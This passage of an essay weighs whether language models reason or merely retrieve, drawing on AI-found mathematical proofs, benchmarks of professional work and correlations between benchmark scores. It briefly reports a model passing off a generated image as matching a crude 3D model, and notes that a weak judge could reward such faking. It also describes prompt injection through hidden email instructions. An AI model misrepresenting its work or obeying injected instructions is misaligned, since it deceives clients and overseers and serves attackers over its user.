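OpenAI announced its refutation of ETH together with results in quantum physics, as Popular AI reported in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science* (2026). One result concerned Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. The theory makes excellent predictions, but nobody had proved that its quantum version is a consistent mathematical object in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). OpenAI's AI proved this for the "pure" theory, which leaves out matter, and a computer checked the proof. The proof solves half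 of a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November, according to Dan Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026).

A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof. But in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee also objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work it relies on. This is partly a matter of fairness to the people who did that work, but the missing credits also make the proof look more original than it is, which affects how to weigh it as evidence. Only specialists who know the literature can correct for that, and they need time to do it.

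The Riemann hypothesis case differs from the ETH case in how much a person contributed. Mathematicians can estimate how many primes lie below a given number with a good formula. For a million, it gives 78,628, and the true count is 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error never grows much faster than the square root of the number, which for a million is 1,000.

Alpöge steered the search for a proof. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarizes his account, in which he moved from a simpler mathematical setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore weaker evidence than the ETH refutation of what a model can do alone. It is still evidence against pure recall, since Claude could not have remembered a crucial step in a proof that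 nobody had written. Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* reported that a human proof was emerging while mathematicians raced to check this one, but that human proof came too late for Claude to have learned from it.

Hardly anyone can yet say why the proof of the Riemann hypothesis works. According to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge tried to produce a readable version and got more than 250,000 pages of what he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". A model that can help prove the hypothesis but can't explain the proof to a mathematician has uneven abilities within a single subject.

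### Combining known techniques

A supporter of the retrieval account can reply that these proofs only rearrange techniques from the training data. The evidence on ETH fits this description fairly well, since the paper draws on earlier work in many places and an elementary proof followed it.

But anyone who makes this reply concedes that the answer itself was not there to recall. The reply also uses "retrieval" in its loosest sense, which covers most human mathematics. Gasarch makes this point by joking that AI is "merely combining known ideas" and writing them up badly, whereas most mathematicians come up with new ideas and write them up well. Mazor and Pass would fail a test that ruled out known techniques, and so would nearly everyone who publishes in a mathematics journal.

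The reply would be more interesting if it ruled something out, and theorists have a way to show that a particular technique cannot solve a particular problem. They imagine that every computer has access to the same magic box, which instantly answers some fixed kind of question. Many proofs about computers would still work, whatever the box did. But theorists have described one box that would make P equal NP and another that would make them different. A proof that worked with every box would have to reach both conclusions, so no proof of that kind can settle whether P equals NP.

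Results like this exclude one technique at a time. Gasarch notes that researchers really want a proof that all the known techniques fail on some problem. If an AI then solved that problem, nobody could say that it had only recombined what it had read, which is always possible to say without such a proof. Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, makes a prediction that could at least turn out wrong, because he believes that P versus NP needs new techniques and that AI won't come up with them on its own. He also writes in that post that he has given up predicting what AI will prove next.

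### Searching with a checker

Another reply is that the models succeed by brute force, trying huge numbers of ideas until one passes a check by a program such as Lean. Howlett reports in *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* that a mathematician compared a result from September to Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue won at chess largely by examining about 200 million positions per second, and its skill was no use for anything else.

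These solutions involve a lot of trial and error. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics’ Biggest Problems* (Awan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to reach a solution to one famous problem, building on earlier human research. The ETH run's 14 million tokens come to about ten million words, which would take someone writing a thousand words a day almost thirty years.

Fourteen million tokens is a lot for a person to write, but it allows very little blind search. If a proof depends on thirty choices, with ten plausible options for each, there are 10^30 combinations, and a run of that length could list fewer than 14 million of them. The model must have chosen well far more often than it would have by chance.

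A checker that marked each choice separately would make the task much easier, because the model would need at most 300 tries. Lean, however, can confirm only that a step follows from the previous ones, not that it helps complete the proof, and most valid steps don't help. Deep Blue had a limited list of legal moves and a formula for scoring each position. A mathematician has neither, and has to judge which ideas are worth pursuing.

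So the reply implies that the model can generate a correct new proof, because a checker can only select from what the model gives it. Human mathematicians would do no better by this standard, since they fill notebooks with failed attempts and rely on colleagues and referees to find the remaining mistakes. But a model can make many more failed attempts than a person can, so its success is weaker evidence of good judgement on any single attempt.

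### Training for mathematics

The strongest reply is that developers have trained these models especially hard on mathematics, so success there may reflect a skill they deliberately built.

When a model solves a problem that had no known answer, the separate-skills account explains it and the retrieval account doesn't. Training on solved problems can't give a model the answer to an unsolved one, so the model must have learned something that works on new cases. Mathematicians also train for years in a narrow field, and few of them prove anything important outside it, but we don't usually conclude from this that they are reciting.

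The breadth of the skill matters. On October 6, OpenAI released a large collection of solutions to open problems, and *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) highlights several from theoretical computer science. One is a proof of the unique games conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. Another is a faster way to multiply large tables of numbers, and a third is a proof that some computations which use very little memory never need random choices. If we add quantum fields and prime numbers, the "separate skill" covers much of what university mathematics departments do. That is far broader than skill at the 15 puzzle, though all of it involves proofs, which are either right or wrong.

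### Counting only the successes

Companies seldom mention their failures when they announce their successes. OpenAI's October release contained 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems. Fortnow notes that its AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given, so it must have been given more than 3,700.

This is a good objection to using these results to estimate how reliable the models are. Someone who gave the same system an open problem of their own should expect it to fail. The solved problems may also be unusually close to known results, so comparing them carefully with the other 90% would help show where the models' limits lie.

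This objection doesn't save the retrieval account, though. If a model could only recall what it had memorized, its chance of solving an open problem would be zero, however many times it tried. If remembered templates instead gave it one chance in a thousand on each attempt, it would have needed about 370,000 attempts to solve 372 problems. That is a hundred times the minimum that Fortnow's figure implies, so OpenAI would have to have hidden an enormous number of failures.

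Mathematicians are no more open about failure. Journals rarely publish failed attempts, and nobody thinks less of a theorem because its author failed to prove nine others. In the 25 years after the Clay Institute announced its seven prize problems in 2000, mathematicians solved only one.

### The claim that models had discovered nothing

In October 2025, Bouchard claimed that no language model had yet made a novel scientific discovery. Whether or not that was true then, it was no longer true within a year. OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, and Williams reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of NYU announced a stronger solution in November. Claude found its refutation of ETH in October 2026.

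Bouchard offered the lack of scientific discoveries as a sign that the models could not produce original ideas, but a new theorem is at least as good a test of originality as a new chemical. Bouchard could insist on the word "scientific", since mathematics involves no experiments. The statement would then still be true, but it would no longer support the conclusion about originality.

People who knew the field much better were also surprised. In 2022 Fortnow wrote that computer scientists were a long way from his dream of an AI that could fill in the details of his informal proofs and verify them. He now says he failed to imagine that within five years AI would find the proofs itself. In January 2026 Gasarch thought the unique games conjecture would take another ten to twenty years to resolve, but it was resolved that autumn.

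These solutions remove one argument for Bouchard's forecast about AGI, but they don't refute the forecast, which also depends on reliability and on learning from a few examples. They also show how quickly an argument based on what models have not yet done can become outdated.

The second premise of the reassuring argument, that models retrieve and blend, can now be true only if "blend" is broad enough to include refuting ETH. But then the third premise fails, because a system that blends in this way can handle at least some situations that are really new. Still, every success described here came in a field where a computer can check whether a proof is right. We would expect such results from a general reasoner, but also from a system with one very strong mathematical skill. They rule out pure recall, but they give little idea of how well the same models would diagnose a patient or negotiate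 a contract, where no program can mark the answer.

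## Uneven results on professional work and their causes

No program can check whether a client will accept a set of architectural drawings or whether a marketing plan will work. Researchers test AI on such work either by giving it to professionals and measuring whether their work improves, or by asking experts to judge what it produces alone. Both methods have given uneven results, and the same model can seem expert on one test and nearly useless on another.

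### Consultants with GPT-4

The experiment behind the phrase "jagged frontier" involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short lesson on writing prompts. Some had to develop a new product and plan its launch, a job divided into 18 tasks. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality.

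The other consultants had to solve a business case by combining figures from a spreadsheet with notes from interviews. The researchers had designed this case so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Without AI, 84.5% of the consultants found the correct answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI.

Many of the consultants who got the case wrong could evidently have solved it without GPT-4. They repeated the model's mistakes because they couldn't tell from the task that it was unlike the ones the model did well. The result doesn't show how often consultants meet such tasks, since the researchers deliberately looked for one. The result is also dated, because GPT-4 was already three years old when the journal Organization Science published the study in March 2026 (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, 2026).

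### Programmers who slowed down

Bouchard cited a 2025 trial by METR as evidence that models had little economic value. Sixteen experienced developers picked 246 tasks, most an hour or two long, from their own to-do lists for large open-source projects. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each task. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports that tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

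This was a demanding test because the developers already knew their projects well and had less to gain from help than a newcomer would. It used models from the first half of 2025, and METR (2026) later repeated it with newer ones. Developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, though the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

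Both figures are consistent with AI having made no difference. METR still thinks AI probably sped the developers up, and that the speedup could be much larger for the people and tasks missing from the experiment. Programmers who rely on AI have little reason to join a trial that may forbid them to use it.

### Tests of whole pieces of work

A trial of this kind measures a person and a model together, so it can't separate what the model can do from how well the person uses it. Three benchmarks instead have the model do a whole piece of work alone. The examples in the table come from a review for Epoch AI by Brand and Burnham (2026), *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*

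| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | Mercor |
| Tasks | 1,320, from 44 occupations | 240 past freelance projects | 480, in banking, consulting and law |
| Example | Prepare a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment | Make a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds | Decide whether data exposed in a breach is personal data under EU law |
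| Average time for a professional | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Judge | Experts in the occupation | Trained human evaluators | An AI model with an expert's checklist |
| Success | At least as good as a professional's work | At least as good as the freelancer's work, and a client would accept it | Every item on the checklist met |

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared unlabelled work by models and people, spending over an hour on each comparison on average. They rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's, the best result of any model. The strongest models were close to parity with professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, but every model did badly in some other sectors.

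GPT-5's losses varied in seriousness. Another group of experts reviewed work that GPT-5 had lost on and rated about 29% of it bad or catastrophic. The catastrophic category, which covers mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis, made up about 3% of the reviewed work. In 23% of cases, the experts preferred GPT-5's version after all.

Brand and Burnham report that the best score on GDPval as of February 2026 was 74%, from GPT-5.2 Pro. In November, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at 88.3% on 213 of the public tasks. Mercor ran this evaluation itself, so the score may not be comparable with those from OpenAI's blind comparisons.

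Scores on the Remote Labor Index started far lower. To build it, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought finished projects from freelancers, along with the client's brief and files. The projects had cost an average of $633. Three people judged each AI attempt by majority vote. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In October 2025, when both the paper and Bouchard's post appeared, this strongly supported Bouchard's view that models could do very little paid work.

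About 46% of the AI deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% included corrupted or empty files. One typical failure was a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. The few successes were mostly in audio and image work, report writing and collecting data from websites. Agents struggled with architecture, games and web development, partly because they couldn't check how their work looked or behaved.

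The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best result by July 2026 was 15.8%, from Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%. Some of the increase may come from better working conditions. The newer models had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent that criticized their drafts. Fable 5 could spend $150 on each project, compared with the original limit of $30 given in Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

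*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) reproduces more of an office's clutter. Teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers spent five to ten days acting out each of 33 projects, leaving an average of 166 files per project. They then wrote tasks that required those files. Each model attempted every task eight times. The first three columns of figures show how often a single attempt succeeded.

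| Model | Banking | Consulting | Law | Succeeded at least once in eight | Succeeded all eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 26.7% | 19.3% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.3% | 22.7% | 18.9% | 40.0% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.6% | 13.2% | 20.2% | 34.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.8% | 12.4% | 23.9% | 37.3% | 6.5% |
| GPT-5 | 27.3% | 12.3% | 15.3% | 31.0% | 7.7% |

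Gemini 3 Flash had the best success rate across all three jobs, 24.0%. GPT-5 did much better in banking than in law, while Gemini 3 Pro did better in law. This suggests that law isn't simply harder than banking for this kind of system, because then all the models should have done worse in law.

In September Mercor released a revised version with 240 tasks. Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* that it no longer rewards noncommittal answers. Gemini 4 Carbon led in November with 84.2%. This score isn't comparable with the earlier 24.0%, because Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* now ranks models by the average share of checklist items they meet, not by the share of tasks they complete. The best average in January was 39.5%, on a different set of tasks. Each task has about four items, so a model that meets 84.2% of them would complete about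 half of the tasks if its misses were scattered at random, and more if they were concentrated in a few tasks.

### Why the tests disagree about the same model

GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 71% of GDPval tasks, completed 23% of APEX-Agents tasks and succeeded on 2.5% of Remote Labor Index projects. The amount of reasoning it did varied between the tests, but that is very unlikely to explain such a large gap.

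The length of the tasks can't explain the uneven results either. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks, yet models did worse on them than on GDPval's. Within GDPval, models did worse on longer tasks, but on the Remote Labor Index their success didn't fall as the time a human needed rose. The Center for AI Safety points out that a skilled musician can transcribe a tune quickly and models can't, while models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

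The kind of output matters more. Most GDPval tasks involve research and writing, while Remote Labor Index projects often call for video, music or 3D models. Brand and Burnham add that the AI models had poor tools for such work. Some worked on a Linux desktop, which does not run Photoshop, so they had to use free alternatives.

The tests also differ in how much a model has to find out for itself. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index supply only the files a task needs, whereas APEX-Agents includes duplicates, half-finished drafts and documents about unrelated clients. The professionals who wrote the APEX-Agents tasks could also try their tasks on leading models and make the tasks harder.

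The benchmarks also define success differently. GDPval counts a tie as a success, so a professional compared with an equally good colleague would succeed at least half the time, and 71% is above that minimum. On APEX-Agents, missing a single item means failure.

Scores can differ widely between tests of the same profession. Gemini 4 Argon scored 82.4% on APEX-Agents in November, and a third of those tasks are legal. On Harvey LAB, a set of 1,749 legal tasks that Mercor also lists, it scored 27.4%, the best result of any model. It scored 71.5% on a test of accounting and 40.6% on one of engineering projects. These tests don't all score work in the same way, so the figures can't rank the professions. But someone could easily find a score to support either a high or a low opinion of AI lawyers.

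A model's score on a single test can also change with its settings. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) ran APEX-Agents with each model's default amount of reasoning and warns against comparing its scores with those on the public leaderboard, where models use their maximum amount of reasoning.

### Practice on work that can be graded

Some of this unevenness has causes unrelated to memorization. The first cause Toner lists is that training with verifiable rewards improves only skills whose results are easy to check.

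Experts can extend this training to new professions by writing checklists, because an AI judge can award a point for each item met. The judge for APEX-Agents agreed with human experts on 98.5% of the items in a trial. Vidgen and colleagues note that these partial scores can be more useful for training than a pass or fail. Mercor also sells more than 50,000 expert-written and graded tasks for training. This may be one reason scores on APEX-Agents rose so fast.

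Design work is harder to grade with a checklist. Mazeika and colleagues tried checklists and found that a deliverable could satisfy every item and still fall short of professional standards. AI judges are not yet good enough to replace people here. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models, but it rated 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects as successes, while human evaluators accepted only 6.3%.

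In a bathroom design task, GPT-5.5 submitted a convincing picture made with an image generator, alongside a crude 3D model that looked nothing like the picture. Such a judge would have to open the 3D file in the right software to notice the mismatch, and AI models are bad at using that software. Training against a judge that missed the mismatch would teach a model to fake more pictures.

This pattern fits the separate-skills account, since each skill improves where someone can grade it. Better grading methods would improve the weak skills, though people may have to do much of the grading in fields such as design.

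### Somebody has to choose the practice

Even when developers can grade a task, they have to decide to train on it. For example, GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5, and Andrej Karpathy attributes this largely to the chess games that OpenAI had added to the training data, rather than to greater general intelligence. The chess experiments described earlier fit this explanation, because successive GPT models improved most on positions that were common in real games.

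The computer scientist Andrew Ng describes the process more generally in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. To make a model say sensible things about a niche in finance or healthcare, researchers may have to find or generate a lot of text about it, remove the poor and duplicate material, and paraphrase the rest. To teach a model to use a web browser, they may have to build many simulated websites for it to practise on. People can handle a much wider range of tasks with far less text and practice. Ng still expects rapid progress, because companies will keep adding skills and models generalize to a limited degree.

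If progress came only from such additions, we might expect abilities to jump in one narrow area at a time. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, found little sign of that in more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, covering over 6,000 tasks. Performance mostly improved broadly and continuously. But they chose text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, so the study would miss a persistent weakness in video editing or technical drawing. Adding data in hundreds of fields at once would also produce broad improvement.

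Karpathy's and Ng's examples therefore suggest that AI systems learn separate skills, though they don't rule out some shared ability. A company can fix a particular weakness by paying for more data and practice, but fixing every weakness at once would take a method that learns from far fewer examples.

### What the model cannot see

Other failures begin before a model does any reasoning. The model receives text as tokens, so a word such as "strawberry" may arrive as two or three pieces instead of ten letters, and the model must have learned the spelling to count the r's. Developers also have to convert images into a form that the network can process, and Ng says the way they do this "still seems like a hack to me".

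Toner gives an example from 2024, when leading models could answer about half of a set of PhD-level science questions but struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. In another example, a model running an online shop complained that the button for publishing its products was broken, when in fact it had not managed to click it.

Getting the model to inspect its own output can sometimes fix a weakness of this kind. Patwardhan and colleagues found black squares in more than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced. They told it to turn each page into an image and inspect it before submitting its work, and gave it other instructions about formatting. The squares disappeared, the share of slide presentations with glaring errors fell from 86% to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. The share of tasks on which the model used its ability to inspect images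 rose from 15% to 97%.

A model's mistakes in reading images don't favour any of the three accounts, because a brilliant accountant with blurred vision would also misread a chart. Better image processing would help. Failing to check a document is a different problem, because a good general reasoner should think to do so without being told. Practice at reviewing its own work might teach a model to do that.

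### What is not in the prompt

Much of what a worker needs to know, such as the unwritten procedures of Toner's grants manager, is not in any prompt. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this matters by cutting GDPval prompts to 42% of their original length. The shorter prompts left out details such as where to find certain data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on these, mainly because it struggled to work out the context.

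No amount of reasoning could reveal a client's preferred format. But the data was still in the files, so GPT-5 sometimes failed because it didn't find what it had been given. A capable new employee would search the files more thoroughly or ask a colleague. The APEX-Agents instructions forbid asking: "You cannot ask for help or further clarification." In all three benchmarks, the model gets one prompt and submits one set of results, whereas a real client would usually see a draft and request changes.

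When a model fails because it lacks information, the failure is equally consistent with every account. Failing to find information that is available suggests that models have separate skills, and that they have had too little practice at searching an unfamiliar office's files. Access to an organization's documents, a memory of earlier jobs and permission to ask questions would remove much of this weakness. Toner suspects that someone who built such a system for Georgetown would have to start again at the next university.

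### Opponents and physical work

When a scientist uses a model for research, everyone in the laboratory wants it to succeed. But a company that lets a model read its email must guard against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a message and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Toner also mentions military work, where a well-resourced enemy has strong reasons to make the system fail.

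Requests can lead a model into mistakes even when they aren't hostile. When Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office, employees asked for tungsten cubes, and Claude started selling metal objects at a loss because it hadn't looked up what they cost. People fall for scams too, so gullibility alone doesn't show that a model only retrieves memorized answers. Training on known attacks and limiting what the model can do without approval both help, but attackers will adapt, and this weakness may never disappear completely.

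Some jobs that look purely mental also have a physical side. An event planner can do most of the work online but may still need to walk around the venue. Toner's husband is a chemist, and when she last visited his laboratory, one of the instruments had a takeaway container taped to it. She doubts that a model on a video call could advise as well as a senior scientist, because it hasn't spent decades tinkering with equipment. Much of that experience was never written down, so a model couldn't have retrieved it or learned it as a skill from text, and a general reasoner would lack it too. Robots could supply some of it. Automated laboratories already mix and measure certain materials, but they are much less suited to improvised repairs.

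### Sutskever on poor generalization

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suspects a deeper problem. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that models generalize dramatically worse than people do. He described one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever expects the second student to have the better career, and thinks models are like the first, but more extreme.

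He used the same idea to explain why models have had less economic effect than people would expect from their high test scores. Companies want good results when they release a model, so researchers take inspiration from the benchmarks when they design its practice tasks. If what the model learns carries over poorly to other work, its scores will rise faster than its usefulness.

This is the separate-skills account again, and it implies that models should do worse on new tasks of the same kind. Mercor wrote 132 new tasks in the style of GDPval. All five leading models it lists scored lower on these than on the public GDPval tasks, by 9.5 to 17.9 percentage points. Mercor sells training data, so it has an interest in finding such gaps, and its tasks may simply be harder. But the models still scored between 69% and 76% on the new tasks, so most of their ability carried over.

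The cost of checking gives a more mundane reason for the weak economic effect. A professional took 404 minutes on average to do one of GDPval's 220 graded tasks, and GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast. But an expert then needed 109 minutes to review its work. Patwardhan and colleagues assume that the expert does the whole job again if the model's version is worse than a professional's, which happened 61% of the time. The average time is then:

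4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The model that was 90 times as fast makes the professional only 1.12 times as fast. GPT-4o, which succeeded 12.5% of the time, would slow the professional down, much as AI slowed the programmers in METR's first trial. If a model succeeded 88% of the time and reviews took as long as before, the professional would be about 2.5 times as fast. Even a model that never failed would make the professional only 3.6 times as fast if someone still reviewed everything. These results are the same whether the model retrieves its answers or reasons its way to them.

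### Are these failures a sign of retrieval?

When models got the edited puzzles wrong, their answers often contained steps from the famous originals. The failures on professional work rarely have such a recognizable source. A corrupted file, a video that stops after eight seconds or a house that changes shape between two drawings doesn't look like the right answer to some other question. The consultants' business case might be an exception, but its designers intended it to make a 2023 model fail.

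The successes are also hard to explain as recalled answers. Two-thirds of the projects in APEX-Agents involve entirely fictional companies, so no document could have contained the valuation or legal opinion the task required. A model might still fill in a remembered template for valuing a company, but it would first have to find the right inputs among more than a hundred files.

Results from repeated attempts suggest that unreliability accounts for much of the failure. In eight tries at each APEX-Agents task, GPT-5.2 completed 40% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time. It had the files, tools and skill to do the other 29%, but succeeded only some of the time. Mazeika and colleagues trace many failures to agents that couldn't check their work and fix mistakes. The Center for AI Safety likewise found that agents were too optimistic about their own output and that a separate critic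 improved it. Mollick's comments similarly improved Fable 5.2's literature course.

Missing context, poor tools and too little practice therefore explain the weak professional results better than retrieval does. But they don't explain every failure. A general reasoner should know to open a file before sending it to a client, whatever the profession, yet models have needed special instructions or training to learn such habits. That counts against the general-reasoning account, so the separate-skills account fits the results best.

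So professional work supports the reassuring argument's first premise, that models fail where a general reasoner would succeed, but gives little support to its second, that they fail because they retrieve. Present failures are also a poor guide to the future. Claude Fable 5 fell short on five out of six freelance projects in July 2026, but nine months earlier the best agent had fallen short on 39 out of 40.

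## Correlations between scores on different benchmarks

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on most others, so a model's score in mathematics is a fairly good guide to its coding. If a model's skills were separate and each had to be trained individually, the scores might not be related. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people's test scores in 1904 and proposed that a single "general intelligence" explained it. Some AI researchers now ask whether something similar explains the scores of language models.

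A correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If each pair of numbers is plotted as a point, the correlation is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie exactly on a falling one, and 0 when they show no upward or downward trend. A rank correlation uses only the order of the models, not their scores. Suppose five models take a mathematics test and a coding test. The model that ranks first in mathematics ranks third in coding, the second and third each move up one place, and the last two keep their places. The rank correlation is 0.7.

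Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. So a model's rank on a mathematics test predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as its rank on another coding test does. But some pairs had only five models in common, so the correlation for any single pair could be far from the true value.

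### One dominant component

Principal component analysis summarizes a whole table of scores, whereas a correlation describes only two benchmarks at a time. It gives each benchmark a weight, adds up each model's weighted scores, and chooses the weights that make the totals differ as much as possible between models. The overall size of the weights is fixed, because doubling them all would double the differences. This total is the first component, and the second is another weighted total that captures as much of the remaining variation as possible. When the first component accounts for much of the variation and every benchmark has a positive weight in it, researchers call it a general factor.

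How large it looks depends partly on how many benchmarks go in. If there are k benchmarks on the same scale, and every pair has the same positive correlation r, then:

share of the first component = r + (1 − r) / k

If every pair of five benchmarks has a correlation of 0.7, the first principal component explains 76% of the variance in standardized scores. It would explain 20% even if the benchmarks were uncorrelated.

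In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounts for about half of the variation in scores. Its twelve largest benchmark weights are similar, from 0.19 to 0.30, so no one kind of test dominates. The exact share is uncertain because Epoch estimated missing scores from the nearest matches in its data.

The second component is much weaker, barely larger than random data would produce. It gives positive weights to tests of agentic work, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on it are all versions of Claude, and the five lowest are all from OpenAI, so Epoch named it "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics.

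Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger table. For *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, they collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled less than a quarter of the table. They then hid some of the scores and predicted them from the rest. Their predictions were most accurate when they described each model with two numbers, and less accurate when they used more. They could predict a model's other scores from five well-chosen benchmarks with a median error of 3.93 percentage points.

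Their first component also tracked general ability. Their second separated coding and long documents from competition mathematics and agentic web searches, whereas Epoch had found agentic work and mathematics on opposite sides. The general factor appears in both datasets, but the smaller component depends on which models and benchmarks the researchers include. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also warn against dropping benchmarks just because their scores are predictable. Half of the prediction errors are larger than the median, and running the test can still show where a particular model fails.

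*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports one of the strongest general factors, which accounts for 90% of the variation among 19 models on five benchmarks. The figure for people is typically 40% to 60%. This gap may not mean that language models have more uniform abilities than people, because the models differed more than the people psychologists usually compare. They ranged from Llama 2, released in July 2023, to the reasoning models of late 2024 and after.

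### Later models are better at almost everything

A general factor can appear even when two skills are unrelated. Suppose four old models score (10, 10), (10, 20), (20, 10) and (20, 20) on two tasks. The correlation between their scores on the two tasks is zero. Four newer models score (80, 80), (80, 90), (90, 80) and (90, 90), again with a correlation of zero. Across all eight models, however, the correlation is 0.98, because the newer models beat the older ones at both tasks.

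Real comparisons can cover a much wider range of models. Epoch points out that one of its benchmarks, which measures the length of tasks that models can complete, has results from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test would rank those two in the same order. Rankings can differ more between benchmarks that cover only recent models.

Krakauer tried to remove this effect by fitting a straight line to the scores on each benchmark over time. Release date accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. He then compared each model's scores with those expected for its release date. Models that did better than expected on one benchmark still tended to do so on the others, with an average correlation of 0.71, and the general factor still accounted for 77% of the remaining variation. So progress over time inflates the general factor but doesn't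 fully explain it.

A straight line is a crude correction, because progress was faster in some years than in others. Comparing models from the same period is better, and Krakauer did this with four of the benchmarks. The general factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following six months, and 64% among four later ones. He suggests that models began to specialize when reasoning models arrived, but acknowledges that the last figure is weak evidence. With only four models and four tests, the first component would account for around 60% of the variation on average even if the scores were random.

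A convincing version of this analysis would need perhaps twenty or more models released within a few months of each other. If their scores on different benchmarks still correlated strongly, release date could not be the reason. Weak correlations would be harder to interpret, because small differences in how a benchmark is run can change the ranking of models with similar ability.

Even models released on the same day differ in size. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) found that a first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variation in benchmark scores and rose steadily with training compute within each family of models. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that such a factor may mostly reflect model size. Similarly, in a school with pupils of all ages, reading, arithmetic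 and shoe size rise together because all three increase with age, not because they share a general ability.

### A perfect correlation between very uneven models

A strong general factor sounds incompatible with jaggedness, but a model can have both. Here are some invented scores:

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest model | 40 | 10 |
| Middle model | 60 | 20 |
| Strongest model | 80 | 30 |
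| People | 50 | 95 |

For every 20 points a model gains on task A, it gains 10 on task B, so the correlation between the tasks is exactly 1 and a model's score on one determines its score on the other. Yet the strongest model scores 30 points above people on task A and 65 below them on task B. It is more uneven than the weakest model, which scores 10 points below people on A and 85 below them on B.

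Jaggedness is measured by comparing models with people, but these correlations compare models only with each other. Adding people as a fourth test-taker lowers the correlation between the two tasks from 1 to −0.08.

This happens with real models too. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found a general factor that accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. They then gave ten models tests that psychologists use on people, including Raven's matrices, which ask for the missing piece of a three-by-three pattern. People in an earlier study got 81% of the picture version right, but a small group of people got less than 45% on a version that used letters and symbols. The models, by contrast, tended to do better with text. In another test, a search for hidden tokens, GPT-5's score rose from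 0.63 to 0.99 when the picture came with a text description that added no information.

The researchers also checked whether models and people found the same versions of the tests hard. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. The other eight models either showed almost no agreement with people or had the order of difficulty reversed. Scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks, though that figure comes from at most ten models.

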